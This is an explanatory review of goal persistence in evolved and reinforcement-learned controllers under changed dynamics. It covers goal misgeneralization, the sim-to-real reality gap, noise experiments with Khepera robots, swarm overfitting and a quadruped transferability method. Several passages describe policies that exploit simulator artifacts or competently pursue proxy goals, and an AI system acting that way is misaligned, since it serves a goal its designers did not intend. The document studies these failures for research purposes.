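# Whether policies selected for their outcomes keep their goals when the environment's regime changes

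## What it means for a selected policy to have a goal and keep it

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning produce control software without anyone writing its rules by hand. An engineer sets a task and a way of scoring performance, a computer tries many behaviours, and the method keeps or strengthens the ones that score well. Researchers have used such methods to make robots walk and to train programs that play video games. The resulting software works under the conditions in which it was scored. When those conditions change, as when a controller moves from a simulator to a real machine, the software may carry on as intended, fail, or stay skilful but work towards something that nobody asked for.

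A policy is the rule a system uses to turn what it observes into actions. Roboticists also call it a controller. The dynamics of an environment are the physical or programmed rules that determine how actions lead to results. For a robot, these include gravity, friction and the response of its motors. For a character in a video game, the game's code sets them. A regime change is a lasting change in the conditions a policy acts under, especially the dynamics.

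### How selection on outcomes works

One example is a small wheeled robot that should cover as much ground as possible without hitting the walls. Its controller is an artificial neural network, a set of simple connected units whose connection strengths determine how the robot turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. The robot's genotype is the list of these strengths as numbers.

The review article *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) describes the following cycle. The algorithm usually begins with a population of random genotypes, so most of the first robots will spin on the spot or drive into a wall. It turns each genotype into a working controller, places the robot in its environment, lets it act for a while and computes a fitness score from its behavior. Genotypes with high fitness become parents. The algorithm copies them with random changes (mutation), mixes parts of different parents (crossover),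 and puts the offspring through the same trial. The cycle typically stops after a set number of trials or once fitness passes a threshold.

The designer decides how much of a robot's method the fitness score measures. An encyclopedia article also titled *Evolutionary Robotics* (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016) distinguishes scores that measure the components of a behaviour, such as wheel speed, from scores that measure its effects, such as distance covered. Scoring distance is selection on outcomes, because the robot can cover the distance in any way it can.

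Reinforcement learning uses reward, a number that can arrive at every step of a run, to look for a policy π with the highest expected total, J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]. Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A common technique is to make an action more likely if it led to more reward than the policy usually earns from the same situation. Basic evolutionary algorithms instead judge the policy as a whole, only after the run ends. *Evolutionary Algorithms*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, describes this as a wasteful use of experience. Even a small game with six states and four actions has 4^6 = 4,096 possible policies.

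Both methods score policies only on runs under the training dynamics, so how a policy would do under other dynamics has no influence on selection. Suppose one wheeled robot turns when its sensors register a wall, and another turns after a fixed number of wheel rotations that happens to suit the simulated room. If both cover the same distance, their scores give no reason to prefer either. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two learned functions can both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance and on the model's inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others.

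Sometimes a policy outscores others by relying on a flaw in its environment, which is called an artifact exploit. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, warn that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's modelling errors and odd corner cases.

### Changes in dynamics, layout and observation

A change in dynamics gives the same action a different result, as when a wheel slips on a wet floor. A change in layout moves the objects, the walls or the starting point, but actions work as before. A change in observation alters the sensor readings that the same state of the world produces.

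One formal model, the contextual Markov decision process, can represent all of these. It includes a setting called the context, which the policy may be unable to observe. The context can alter the transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), the distribution of starting states and the observation function. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses the model for changes in dynamics, where the context alters physical properties such as gravity and friction while the reward function stays fixed.

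Roboticists study such changes as the reality gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the real device. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines it as the policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues instead use "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments and "performance gap" for the difference in scores. The distinction is useful because a policy can transfer well from a poor simulator if it is insensitive to what the simulator gets wrong. Perception contributes to the gap, but most of the research concerns dynamics. Real materials deform, friction varies with speed, and a battery's voltage drops under load, so a real motor may deliver less torque than the simulated one. In two well-known experiments, one with small wheeled robots and one with a four-legged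 robot, researchers evolved controllers in simulation and then ran them on the hardware.

Research on goal misgeneralization mostly studies changes in the environment's layout. The term covers a policy that stays competent after a change but pursues an outcome other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), for example, a game agent often ran past the coin that its reward depended on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze. In training the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, meaning one that accompanies the intended outcome in training but may not do so later. The paper's mathematical setting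 also allows the transition rules to vary, but in the example only the cheese's position changes. The available test environments may have encouraged this emphasis on layout. *Explore-Go* (2024) observes that in several environments from Procgen and Minigrid, two popular benchmarks, the tasks differ only in their starting state.

The split probably has a deeper reason. Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding the reward function. If that is right, new dynamics damage a policy's skill first, and once it can no longer act competently, its behavior is weak evidence of its goal. Moving the coin doesn't affect the policy's skill. A change in dynamics that leaves the policy competent is a more awkward case, but also a more informative one.

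### Reading a goal from behaviour

Nobody writes a goal into a selected policy, so an observer has to infer one from what the policy does. Shah and colleagues call a policy's behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if the policy performs that goal's task well there without further tuning. By this definition, a policy's behaviour during training can be consistent with many goals. If a mouse runs to the corner and finds cheese there, its behaviour is consistent with seeking the corner and with seeking the cheese.

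Only a change of conditions separates the candidates, so it makes sense to define a policy's goal as the outcome its behaviour reliably brings about across changed conditions, whatever the designer intended. The practical test is to take away the means the policy used before and see whether it finds another way to the same outcome. A delivery robot that always takes the left corridor to its charging station may be heading for the station, or it may just be turning left. If someone blocks the corridor and the robot goes round by the right, that one trip is better evidence that it is heading for the station than any number of trips down the left.

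Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a trajectory, the record of a policy's run. In the first, the policy is an "agent" that acts to obtain reward under some reward function, and in the second it is a "device", a rule that optimises nothing. Each explanation assigns the trajectory a probability, averaged over the reward functions or devices under consideration. They say a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and the agent explanation gives its trajectories the higher probability on average.

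They tried the calculation in a small grid maze, starting from a policy that had solved the maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. Such a policy might find the goal wherever it is, go reliably to the goal's old location, or follow a memorised path and get stuck when the start moves. The calculation put the probability of an agent at 0.9999 for both the policy that found the goal and the one that went to the old location, and at about 0.07 for the one that got stuck. But it also gave 0.9999 for the successful run in the unchanged maze, where a policy following a memorised path would behave the same way. A high probability based on training runs alone is therefore weak evidence of an agent. They also acknowledge that the method becomes intractable in large environments, which leaves most real cases to informal judgement.

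Agents can behave consistently enough outside training to reveal preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some of them with a second object in a later stage of training. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had never rewarded choosing between objects. Yet scores given to each object, based on some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted which object it chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The result shows coherent preferences among new objects, but the rules of movement never changed, so it doesn't show how new dynamics would affect those preferences.

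### Four possible findings after a change

| Finding | What the policy does after the change | What follows about its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and skill both persist | Reaches the same outcome, by other means if the old ones no longer work | The case for attributing that goal grows stronger |
| Skill failure | Gets stuck, falls over or acts erratically | Its behaviour does not show what the goal is |
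| Goal misgeneralization | Acts competently and reliably brings about a different outcome | The goal was a proxy for the intended outcome |
| Loss of an artifact | May act much as before, but no longer scores | The score reflected an error or peculiarity of the training environment |

Shah and colleagues studied an agent that shows both skill failure and goal misgeneralization. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a simulated world, and it learned to follow an expert bot that did so. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles as capably as before, but it followed the new bot and incurred repeated penalties, even though its observations included its past reward. An agent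 acting at random would have done far better, which is one reason to treat goal misgeneralization as the more serious failure. The change of bot fits the earlier classification only loosely, because the physics stayed the same but another actor's movements are part of how an environment responds.

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward and goal-directed behaviour. Shah and colleagues also require that the policy be capable of the intended goal after the change. They provisionally count a policy as capable of a task if tuning would make it good at the task quickly, compared with learning it from scratch. Suppose a robot trained to carry a crate to a loading bay drops every crate on a newly icy floor but still drives reliably to the bay. This would probably be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. If no quick tuning could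 teach the robot to hold a crate on ice, Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. The extra condition matters more for changes in dynamics than for moved coins, because new dynamics can make the policy incapable of the intended goal.

It is often harder to tell skill failure from the loss of an artifact, because a high score collapses in both cases. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. A robot trained there could repeat the movement just as competently on the real machine without ever having done the task. The survey recommends checking such success criteria against physical outcomes. If the simulated dynamics are suspect, it recommends replaying identical commands in simulation and on the hardware and comparing the responses. Both checks require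 more than a record of success or failure. Mixed cases are also likely. For example, a robot whose gait gets its speed from an error in simulated foot contact may lose the artifact and its balance at the same moment.

### Whether a fixed reactive policy has a goal at all

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a policy reactive if it selects its action directly from the current observation, without planning with a world model. If the policy's rule is also fixed after training, one could argue that it has no goal. On this view, a robot following the policy reaches its charging station because the rule suits the building, and the word "goal" adds nothing to a description of the rule.

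Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a stricter notion of a goal. They describe a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, which generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the results with a learned transition model and rates them with a learned reward model. In such a system, skill and goal are partly held in separate components. Improving the transition model would probably reduce skill failures, but if the reward model is biased, it could also make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong outcome. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far single networks trained without an explicit model do something equivalent.

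Shah and colleagues say that their behavioural definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. Even a reactive rule can meet it. A robot that always steers towards a lamp will correct for a shove or a slipping wheel, because it adjusts its course with each new observation. There is some evidence from real robots that reactive control copes with changed conditions. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) cites earlier work in which controllers with a reactive disposition transferred better to real robots than controllers that had not been rewarded for reactivity, whatever the noise conditions during evolution. Better transfer shows better performance and does not by itself establish that a goal survived, but it counts against the idea that a reactive rule must fail when the dynamics change.

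The objection is still partly right, because a fixed reactive policy can use only the means that its rule already contains. The lamp-seeking robot may slide past a narrow post and then push against a wide wall until its battery runs out, and there is no single right answer to whether it "really" had the goal of reaching the lamp. Shah and colleagues accept a similar consequence of their own definition, under which goals depend on the environment and no unique objective describes a policy everywhere. Anyone who claims that a policy kept its goal therefore has to say which changes it kept the goal through.

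## Small wheeled robots that relied on the noise level of their simulator

A change in the amount of random error in a robot's sensors and motors can alone break a controller that worked well before. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs developed on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey wanted to know whether a simulator based on careful measurements, with suitable noise, could prevent this. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), they evolved controllers in simulation under three amounts of noise and then ran them on a real robot.

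### The Khepera robot and its simulator

Jakobi and colleagues used a Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across and 3 cm high with two motorised wheels. Eight infrared sensors around its body detect nearby objects and can also measure ambient light. Its motors are very accurate, and the researchers acknowledge that it is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

They began with simplified equations for the robot's movement and for the light reaching its sensors, then fitted the constants to measurements of the real robot's responses. To calculate an infrared reading, for example, the simulator traced ten rays from the sensor and gave nearby objects more weight than distant ones. It left out details that seemed unimportant, such as the height of objects, and ignored differences between individual sensors.

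In the obstacle-avoidance task, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm × 50 cm arena containing four cardboard cylinders. The fitness score was F = V(1 − √D), where V measures wheel speed and D measures how far turns to one side outweigh turns to the other. Another group's earlier version of this score also penalised closeness to objects. Jakobi and colleagues dropped that term because a robot in a cluttered arena has to avoid objects anyway to keep moving fast and straight.

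In the light-seeking task, the robot started at one end of a larger arena, facing a random direction, with a desk lamp at the other end. Its fitness was 1/Σd², where d is its distance from the lamp at each time step, so it scored higher the sooner it got close to the lamp.

The controllers were small recurrent neural networks, in which units can feed signals back to one another. Each evolutionary run used one of three noise levels: none, the level measured on the real robot, or double that level. There were five runs for each task and noise level, thirty in all.

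The authors then gave each resulting controller two marks out of ten, one for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and one for how closely its behaviour on the real robot matched the simulation.

| Task | Noise in the simulator | Average mark for behaviour | Average mark for match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | As observed | 6.0 | 8.0 |
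| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | As observed | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Runs with the observed noise level had the best average marks for both behaviour and match with reality in both tasks. However, the marks are subjective, and each average covers only five controllers. One light seeker from the double-noise runs got 2 for its match with reality. Excluding it would raise that group's average to 6.25, above the average for the runs without noise. A controller can also match reality well without performing well. Another light seeker got 10 for match because it behaved identically in simulation and reality, but only 5 for behaviour.

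### Two controllers that failed on the real robot

Without noise, a simulated robot always reacts the same way to the same situation. One obstacle avoider evolved without noise always turned exactly ninety degrees, so it could circle the room indefinitely and score well even though its network could not detect objects on one side. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were never exactly ninety degrees. It could not settle into the circuit and ended up hitting objects.

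The light seeker with the mark of 2 had the opposite problem, because it needed more noise than the real robot had. It had one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. Light on the left sped up the right wheel and turned the robot left, towards the lamp. When the robot faced the lamp exactly, both sensors caught only a little light. The network sorted readings into bands, and those in the lowest band did not drive the wheels forward.

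At the real robot's noise level, the two sensor readings never rose above the lowest band at the same time. The robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and occasionally backed away into the rear wall. The simulator had twice as much noise, which sometimes pushed both readings above the lowest band, so the robot moved forward. In the simulator, it sought light almost optimally.

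Selection can therefore exploit a simulator with too little noise or one with too much. Some roboticists, including Husbands and Harvey, had proposed adding extra noise as a safety margin, hoping that a controller able to cope with it would also cope with the simulator's other errors. Jakobi and colleagues found only inconclusive support for this idea, and the jittering robot shows how it can fail.

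### Minimal simulations

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, attributed such failures to the doubled noise being present in every trial, so that a controller could rely on it and still score well. Jakobi's remedy was to change the simulator from one trial to the next.

The designer first lists the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, which Jakobi calls the base set. The simulator models these roughly. It also contains features that the program needs to run but that have no counterpart in reality, which he calls implementation aspects. Before each trial, the program varies the implementation aspects so widely that they become useless as a guide to action. It varies the base set slightly, by about as much as the designer thinks the model could be wrong.

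The method works because fitness is an average over several trials. Suppose an arbitrary feature takes one particular form in a third of the trials, and a controller scores 100 in those trials and 0 in the rest. Its average is about 33, so a controller that ignores the feature and always scores 60 will beat it. Domain randomization in deep learning relies on a similar principle.

In Jakobi's first experiment, a Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulator had no T-junction. When the virtual robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it into the middle of a second one, facing the wall. This left a wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening, so the program made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. It also varied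 the width and length of the corridors, the robot's starting angle and the response of its wheels and sensors.

The simulator took about 300 lines of code. A controller evolved in it turned the correct way in all 60 trials on the real robot. A third of those trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation, where widths ranged from 13 to 23 cm.

The second experiment used Sussex's gantry robot, a camera that moves around an arena on an overhead frame as if it were on wheels. It had to approach a white triangle and not a white square, under lamps that flashed at different frequencies. Controllers that researchers had previously evolved for this task on the robot itself were about 80% reliable in certain constrained lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

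Jakobi's simulator specified only that a pixel showing either shape would be brighter than one showing a wall. Within those limits, brightness varied differently from trial to trial, and pixels showing the floor or ceiling could take any value. The resulting controller succeeded in 195 of 200 trials on the real robot under the flashing lamps.

In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi later applied the method to an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors. The simulated dynamics were accurate for successful walking but false for other movements, since even a leg in the air contributed to the robot's speed. This error was harmless because the fastest way to walk in the simulator was to lift the legs that were moving the wrong way, which is also how the real robot should walk. Jakobi reports perfect transfer to the real machine. A simulator can thus be badly wrong about most of what a robot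 might do and still produce a working controller, as long as the errors don't reward the wrong behaviour.

The method still depends on the designer's judgement. Implementation aspects can be hard to spot, and a controller can rely on anything that all versions of such an aspect have in common. Too much variation can also prevent good controllers from evolving, as happened in run after run when Jakobi first tried the gantry task with the network type from the earlier experiments.

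Jakobi also changed the definition of successful transfer. In the 1995 study, the real robot had to behave as it had in simulation, but in Jakobi's 1997 study it only had to do the task reliably. The later criterion is closer to the question of whether a policy keeps its goal, because it depends only on the outcome.

### Evolved networks and assembled controllers in robot swarms

Mauro Birattari's group at the Université libre de Bruxelles has studied the reality gap in swarms, groups of simple robots that do a task together without a central controller. Its experiments use the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot 7 cm across. In *AutoMoDe* (2014), Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues compared two automatic methods of designing the robot's control software, EvoStick and Vanilla. EvoStick evolves a neural network. Vanilla selects and tunes ready-made modules, such as moving towards a light or stopping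 when the floor is black, and combines them with rules for switching between them.

Vanilla performed better on both tasks, which were gathering in one place and a simplified form of foraging. The two methods also used different optimisation algorithms, so the researchers built a third method that trained EvoStick's type of network with Vanilla's algorithm. This third method never did better than EvoStick, which suggests Vanilla's advantage came from its modules.

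In *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison on five new tasks, set by researchers who did not know which methods were being compared. Vanilla again beat EvoStick, but human designers who worked with the same modules beat Vanilla. Chocolate, a version of Vanilla with a stronger optimisation algorithm, then outperformed the human designers. The experiments took 350 runs with a swarm of 20 robots.

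These studies left open whether a more advanced evolutionary method would close the gap. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested EvoStick and eight variants of three more advanced algorithms in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. They ran each method ten times on each of five missions, with 200,000 simulation runs per design, and tested every controller on 20 real e-pucks. For comparison, they included Chocolate and a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns for a random time.

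In simulation, the evolved networks did about as well as Chocolate or sometimes better, and all the methods clearly beat the random walk. On the real robots, the evolved networks did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The evolutionary methods also no longer differed from one another, so the more advanced algorithms brought no practical benefit.

All the methods used noise in the simulator and random starting conditions, the standard precautions against the reality gap, but these were not enough for the evolved networks. They are also less demanding than Jakobi's method, which would require varying every property the simulator might get wrong, such as friction, between trials.

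One controller can do better than another in simulation but worse in reality, which *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) calls "rank inversion". A simulator that exaggerates every score might still help an engineer choose between controllers, as long as it ranks them correctly.

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, measured how common such errors are. They collected 1,021 controllers and their scores on real robots from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 missions, and compared 43,520 pairs. The simulator used for the design correctly predicted the better controller of a pair only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

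They also measured how far the predicted scores were from the real ones, using the squared relative error, ((predicted − real)/real)². The median was almost 26 for evolved networks, 0.1 for controllers assembled from modules and 0.08 for controllers written by people. An error of 26 means the prediction missed by about five times the real score, and an error of 0.1 means it missed by about a third.

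### Overfitting or a more complex reality

Birattari's group argues that the drop in performance comes mainly from overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training data and then does poorly on new data. On this account, an evolved network fits the peculiarities of its simulator, so its performance can drop in a different environment even if that environment is no more complex. A more common explanation is that reality is more complex than any simulator.

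Ligot and Birattari, in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, tested the argument without real robots. They designed controllers in one simulated model and ran them in another, which they call a pseudo-reality. They could also swap the two models. If complexity caused the drop, the drop should appear only when controllers move to the more complex model. They report a drop even where they could rule out that the pseudo-reality was more complex. For EvoStick's foraging controllers, the drop was statistically significant (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷).

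They had chosen that pseudo-reality by trial and error to reproduce results from real robots, which makes the drop less surprising. They therefore ran a second experiment with many models drawn at random from a range around the original one, and the results held up. Performance can thus drop without any added complexity, though complexity may still play a part on real robots. The jittering Khepera supports the same conclusion, since the real robot was less noisy than the simulator in which its controller evolved.

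In Hasselmann and colleagues' experiments with real robot swarms, a random walk performed almost as well in reality as in simulation. They conclude that the simulator was reasonably faithful, and that the random walk's performance held up because nobody had optimised it in simulation. The performance of Chocolate, which can produce a much narrower range of behaviours than a neural network, dropped relatively little.

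Each comparison has another possible explanation. The random walk does not use the positions of other robots, so errors in how the simulator models the sensing of neighbours cannot affect it. People designed Chocolate's modules, and their knowledge of real robots may have helped as much as the narrower range of behaviours. A more direct test would check whether longer optimisation raises scores in simulation while lowering them in reality. Hasselmann and colleagues cite earlier results suggesting that stopping optimisation early could make evolved networks more robust, but they say a reliable method needs more research.

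The real swarms also met conditions that the simulator had left out or simplified. Simulated robots slid past one another and along the walls, while real ones more often got stuck, probably because the simulator did not model friction accurately enough. The simulated robots were also identical, whereas real ones differ slightly in their sensors and motors. These differences still matter, but there is strong evidence that overfitting explains why they ruined one controller and barely affected another.

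The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If missing detail were the whole problem, better simulators would solve it. The review *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* considers this unlikely for swarms, partly because simulating thousands of robots in detail would take too much computing power. Ligot and Birattari tried using a pseudo-reality to choose between finished controllers. This method identified the better of two controllers 54% of the time, a significant improvement on 47% but little better than chance. The transferability approach, which other researchers tested on a four-legged robot, uses occasional trials on the real machine to guide selection.

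Recent work still relies heavily on simulation. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) uses measurements from real robots to correct the simulator step by step. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) describes controllers that coped with new corridor layouts without retraining, but they were trained entirely in simulation. According to the paper, evolving controllers on a physical swarm could cause catastrophic collisions because the algorithms change the networks' weights at random.

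### Whether the robots lost a skill or changed their goal

The Khepera that circled the room shows a skill failure combined with the loss of a simulator artifact. Selection had rewarded fast movement with balanced turns, and the controller achieved this by relying on perfect repeatability, which existed only in the simulator. The real robot still made turns of roughly ninety degrees, but it collided with objects and did not reliably produce any other outcome.

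The jittering light seeker is less clear-cut, but skill failure is the better description unless further trials showed that it reliably turned to the lamp from any starting direction and held that position. Its wiring did turn it towards the light, which gives some support to the reading that its goal had always been to face the lamp and that the surplus noise happened to carry it forward. But the robot also sometimes backed away into the wall, which is hard to reconcile with competently pursuing that goal.

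The robots in the real swarms also tended to gather against the walls. Friction is a simpler explanation for this than a new goal. Being stuck at a wall isn't evidence that a robot was heading there, so a fair test would have to free it and see whether it returned.

The gantry robot provides the best evidence that a goal survived the transfer. It reached the triangle from four starting positions, on either side of the square, despite unreliable motors and flashing lamps. In two of its five failures, it missed the triangle, turned until the triangle came back into view and headed straight for it, but ran out of time. One would expect a policy that aims at the triangle to correct a miss in this way.

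Even so, the trials do not show whether the robot's goal was the triangle itself. Its network received input from only a few pixels of the camera image, and in every trial the alternative was the same white square. The robot may have been heading for a slanted white edge, which would have earned the same score as seeking the triangle in both the simulator and the arena. Varying the lighting and motor response cannot distinguish these two goals, but a trial with a different slanted shape could.

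## A four-legged robot whose best simulated gaits failed on the real machine

Legged robots move by striking the ground and pushing off from it, and simulators model these contacts poorly. An evolutionary algorithm therefore has more simulator errors to exploit in walking than in driving on a flat floor. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) studied the problem with a robot whose gait had only two adjustable parameters, so they could compare the whole range of possible gaits in simulation and in reality.

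### The robot and its gait

The robot came from a commercial kit and had four legs with two motors each. A motion-capture system tracked its movements, and the researchers simulated it with the physics engine Bullet. Each motor swung back and forth once a second. The target angle of motor i at time t was

α(i, t) = (5π/12) · dir(i) · p₁ − (5π/12) · p₂ · sin(2πt − φ(i)).

The first evolved number, p₁, shifts the centre of the swing, and the second, p₂, sets its size. Both lie between 0 and 1. The term dir(i) is 1 for the front-right and rear-left legs and −1 for the other two, so the shift has opposite signs on the two diagonal pairs of legs. The phase φ(i) makes each leg's lower motor run a quarter of a cycle behind its upper one.

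This formula does not use the robot's sensors, so the motors receive the same commands whether the robot is walking, slipping or lying on its side. Fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

Mouret and colleagues evolved gaits in simulation ten times and tried the best gait from each run on the real robot. In simulation, these gaits covered 1,294 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 55 mm. On the robot, they covered 411 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 425 mm. Because the ten gaits performed almost equally well in simulation, their simulated scores were almost useless for predicting which ones would fail on the robot.

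### Two maps of every possible gait

Two numbers define each gait, so every gait can be plotted as a point on a square. Mouret and colleagues ran 5,500 trials in simulation and another 5,500 on the real robot, then interpolated within each set to make two fitness maps, one for simulation and one for the real robot.

The simulated map has four main peaks. The real robot's map is noisier but simpler, and seems to have only one important peak. The high areas of the two maps overlap in one small zone. Gaits in the top left corner score well in simulation and very badly on the robot, so an evolutionary run that ends there produces a typical reality gap.

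Many gaits in the shared zone cover more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the real robot, comparable to gaits that people had tuned by hand. The simulated and real movements also look alike in this zone. The best possible distance was about 1,500 mm on both maps, so the real robot could walk as far as the simulated one, though often with different gaits.

The researchers blame the failures on two weaknesses of the simulator. First, it models slipping poorly. A real foot can stick, slide or leave the ground from one moment to the next, but simulators save computing time with simplified models, such as contact at single points or between springs and dampers, as Aljalbout and colleagues explain. If a gait gets its speed from the way a foot slides, its score depends on one of the least accurate parts of the simulation. Second, the simulator is less reliable for gaits that often leave the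 robot off balance. A steady gait can absorb a foot landing slightly early, but the same error may determine which way a tipping robot falls.

Mouret and colleagues expect a trade-off between simulated fitness and transfer because they think the best simulated gaits are often highly dynamic and depend strongly on unrealistic effects. The maps for their robot only partly support this, since one area of high simulated fitness did transfer to the real machine.

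### The transferability approach

Mouret and colleagues left the simulator as it was and had the evolutionary algorithm learn where to trust it. They define a transferability function, which gives each possible solution a score for how well simulation matches reality. An exact calculation would mean trying every gait on the robot, so the algorithm estimates the function from a few trials:

1. Before evolution begins, run a few gaits on the robot and compare the path of its body with the simulated path.
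2. In each generation, simulate all 40 gaits in the population. Record the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading.
3. Estimate the transferability of each gait from the gaits already tried on the robot, giving more weight to those with similar values on these three measures.
4. Select gaits on two objectives, simulated distance and estimated transferability. The selection method, NSGA-II, looks for the best compromises between them.
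5. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the rest of the population on the robot, and use the result to update the estimate.
6. After 200 generations, take the gait with the greatest simulated distance among those whose estimated transferability exceeds a threshold set by the user.

The researchers argue that recognising an untrustworthy simulation can be much easier than learning from the robot trials how far a gait will carry the real robot. Predicting that distance, in their view, amounts to rebuilding a simulator from a handful of trials. An untrustworthy simulation can sometimes be recognised with a simple check. In many simulators, for example, robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on body height is enough to detect this.

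The resulting gait covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality after only 11 trials on the robot, according to Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*. Mouret and colleagues compared the approach with four alternatives, running each method at least ten times:

| Method | Use of the real robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution on the robot itself | 20 trials (4 gaits over 5 generations) | Shorter real distance than the transferability approach |
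| Evolution in simulation only | Final gait only | Large reality gap |
| Evolution in simulation, then local search | 10 search steps on the robot | Significantly better than simulation only, but much worse than the transferability approach |
| Learned estimate of real fitness | A few trials to fit the estimate | Better than simulation only, but not significantly better than evolution on the robot |

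The real robot walked farthest with the transferability approach, and the difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.006). However, the task was easy because there were only two numbers to set and many good gaits to find. Evolution on the robot was also at a disadvantage because it had very few trials and normally needs far more.

The gait found with this approach fell well short of the 1.5 m that the real robot could reach. *Crossing the Reality Gap* acknowledges this, and *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) objects more generally that the best solutions often exploit the dynamics of the system and the peculiarities of its environment. An algorithm that avoids behaviors the simulator models inaccurately may miss those solutions.

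Unlike Jakobi's use of noise, the method doesn't require the designer to decide which features of the simulator to vary. Other studies have since used it to evolve gaits for six-legged and two-legged robots with no more than 25 physical trials. *20 Years of Reality Gap* extends the idea, arguing that future simulators should attach a confidence estimate to each fitness score they predict.

The second objective favours gaits whose success does not depend on the simulator's errors, but the selected gait is still a fixed rhythm that cannot adjust when something goes wrong. When one of the original gaits failed on the robot, the motors repeated the movements that had scored well in simulation, and the robot covered little ground. The gait mainly lost performance that had depended on the simulator's errors. There is no sign that the failed gaits were competently pursuing some other outcome.

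### How the gap changes over generations

If evolution exploits a simulator's errors, the gap between simulated and real performance should widen as selection continues. *Robots Need Some Education* (van Diggelen, 2025) tested this working hypothesis on six robot bodies built from the same set of modules. The bodies had evolved in earlier work and were chosen to differ as much as possible in shape.

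For each body, van Diggelen evolved a gait in simulation 31 times, with 100 generations per run. Fitness was average speed over 30 seconds. At every tenth generation, van Diggelen tested the controller with the median score among the 31 best on the real robot in three trials, and did the same with the fastest controller from all the runs. The gap was the absolute difference between a controller's simulated speed and its average real speed.

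| Body | How it moved | Average gap (cm/s) | Trend per generation (cm/s) | R² of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko | Stepping | 1.04 | +0.004 | 0.05 |
| Spider | Stepping | 1.09 | +0.009 | 0.20 |
| Stingray | Slipping, but less in reality than in simulation | 1.82 | +0.004 | 0.47 |
| Blokky | Sliding | 1.92 | +0.001 | 0.003 |
| Salamander | Sliding | 2.25 | +0.011 | 0.56 |
| Snake | Rolling sideways | 2.27 | +0.006 | 0.02 |

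All six trends point upwards, but for three of them a straight line accounts for 5% or less of the variation (R²). The evidence for steady growth is reasonable for Salamander and Stingray, weak for Spider and practically absent for the rest.

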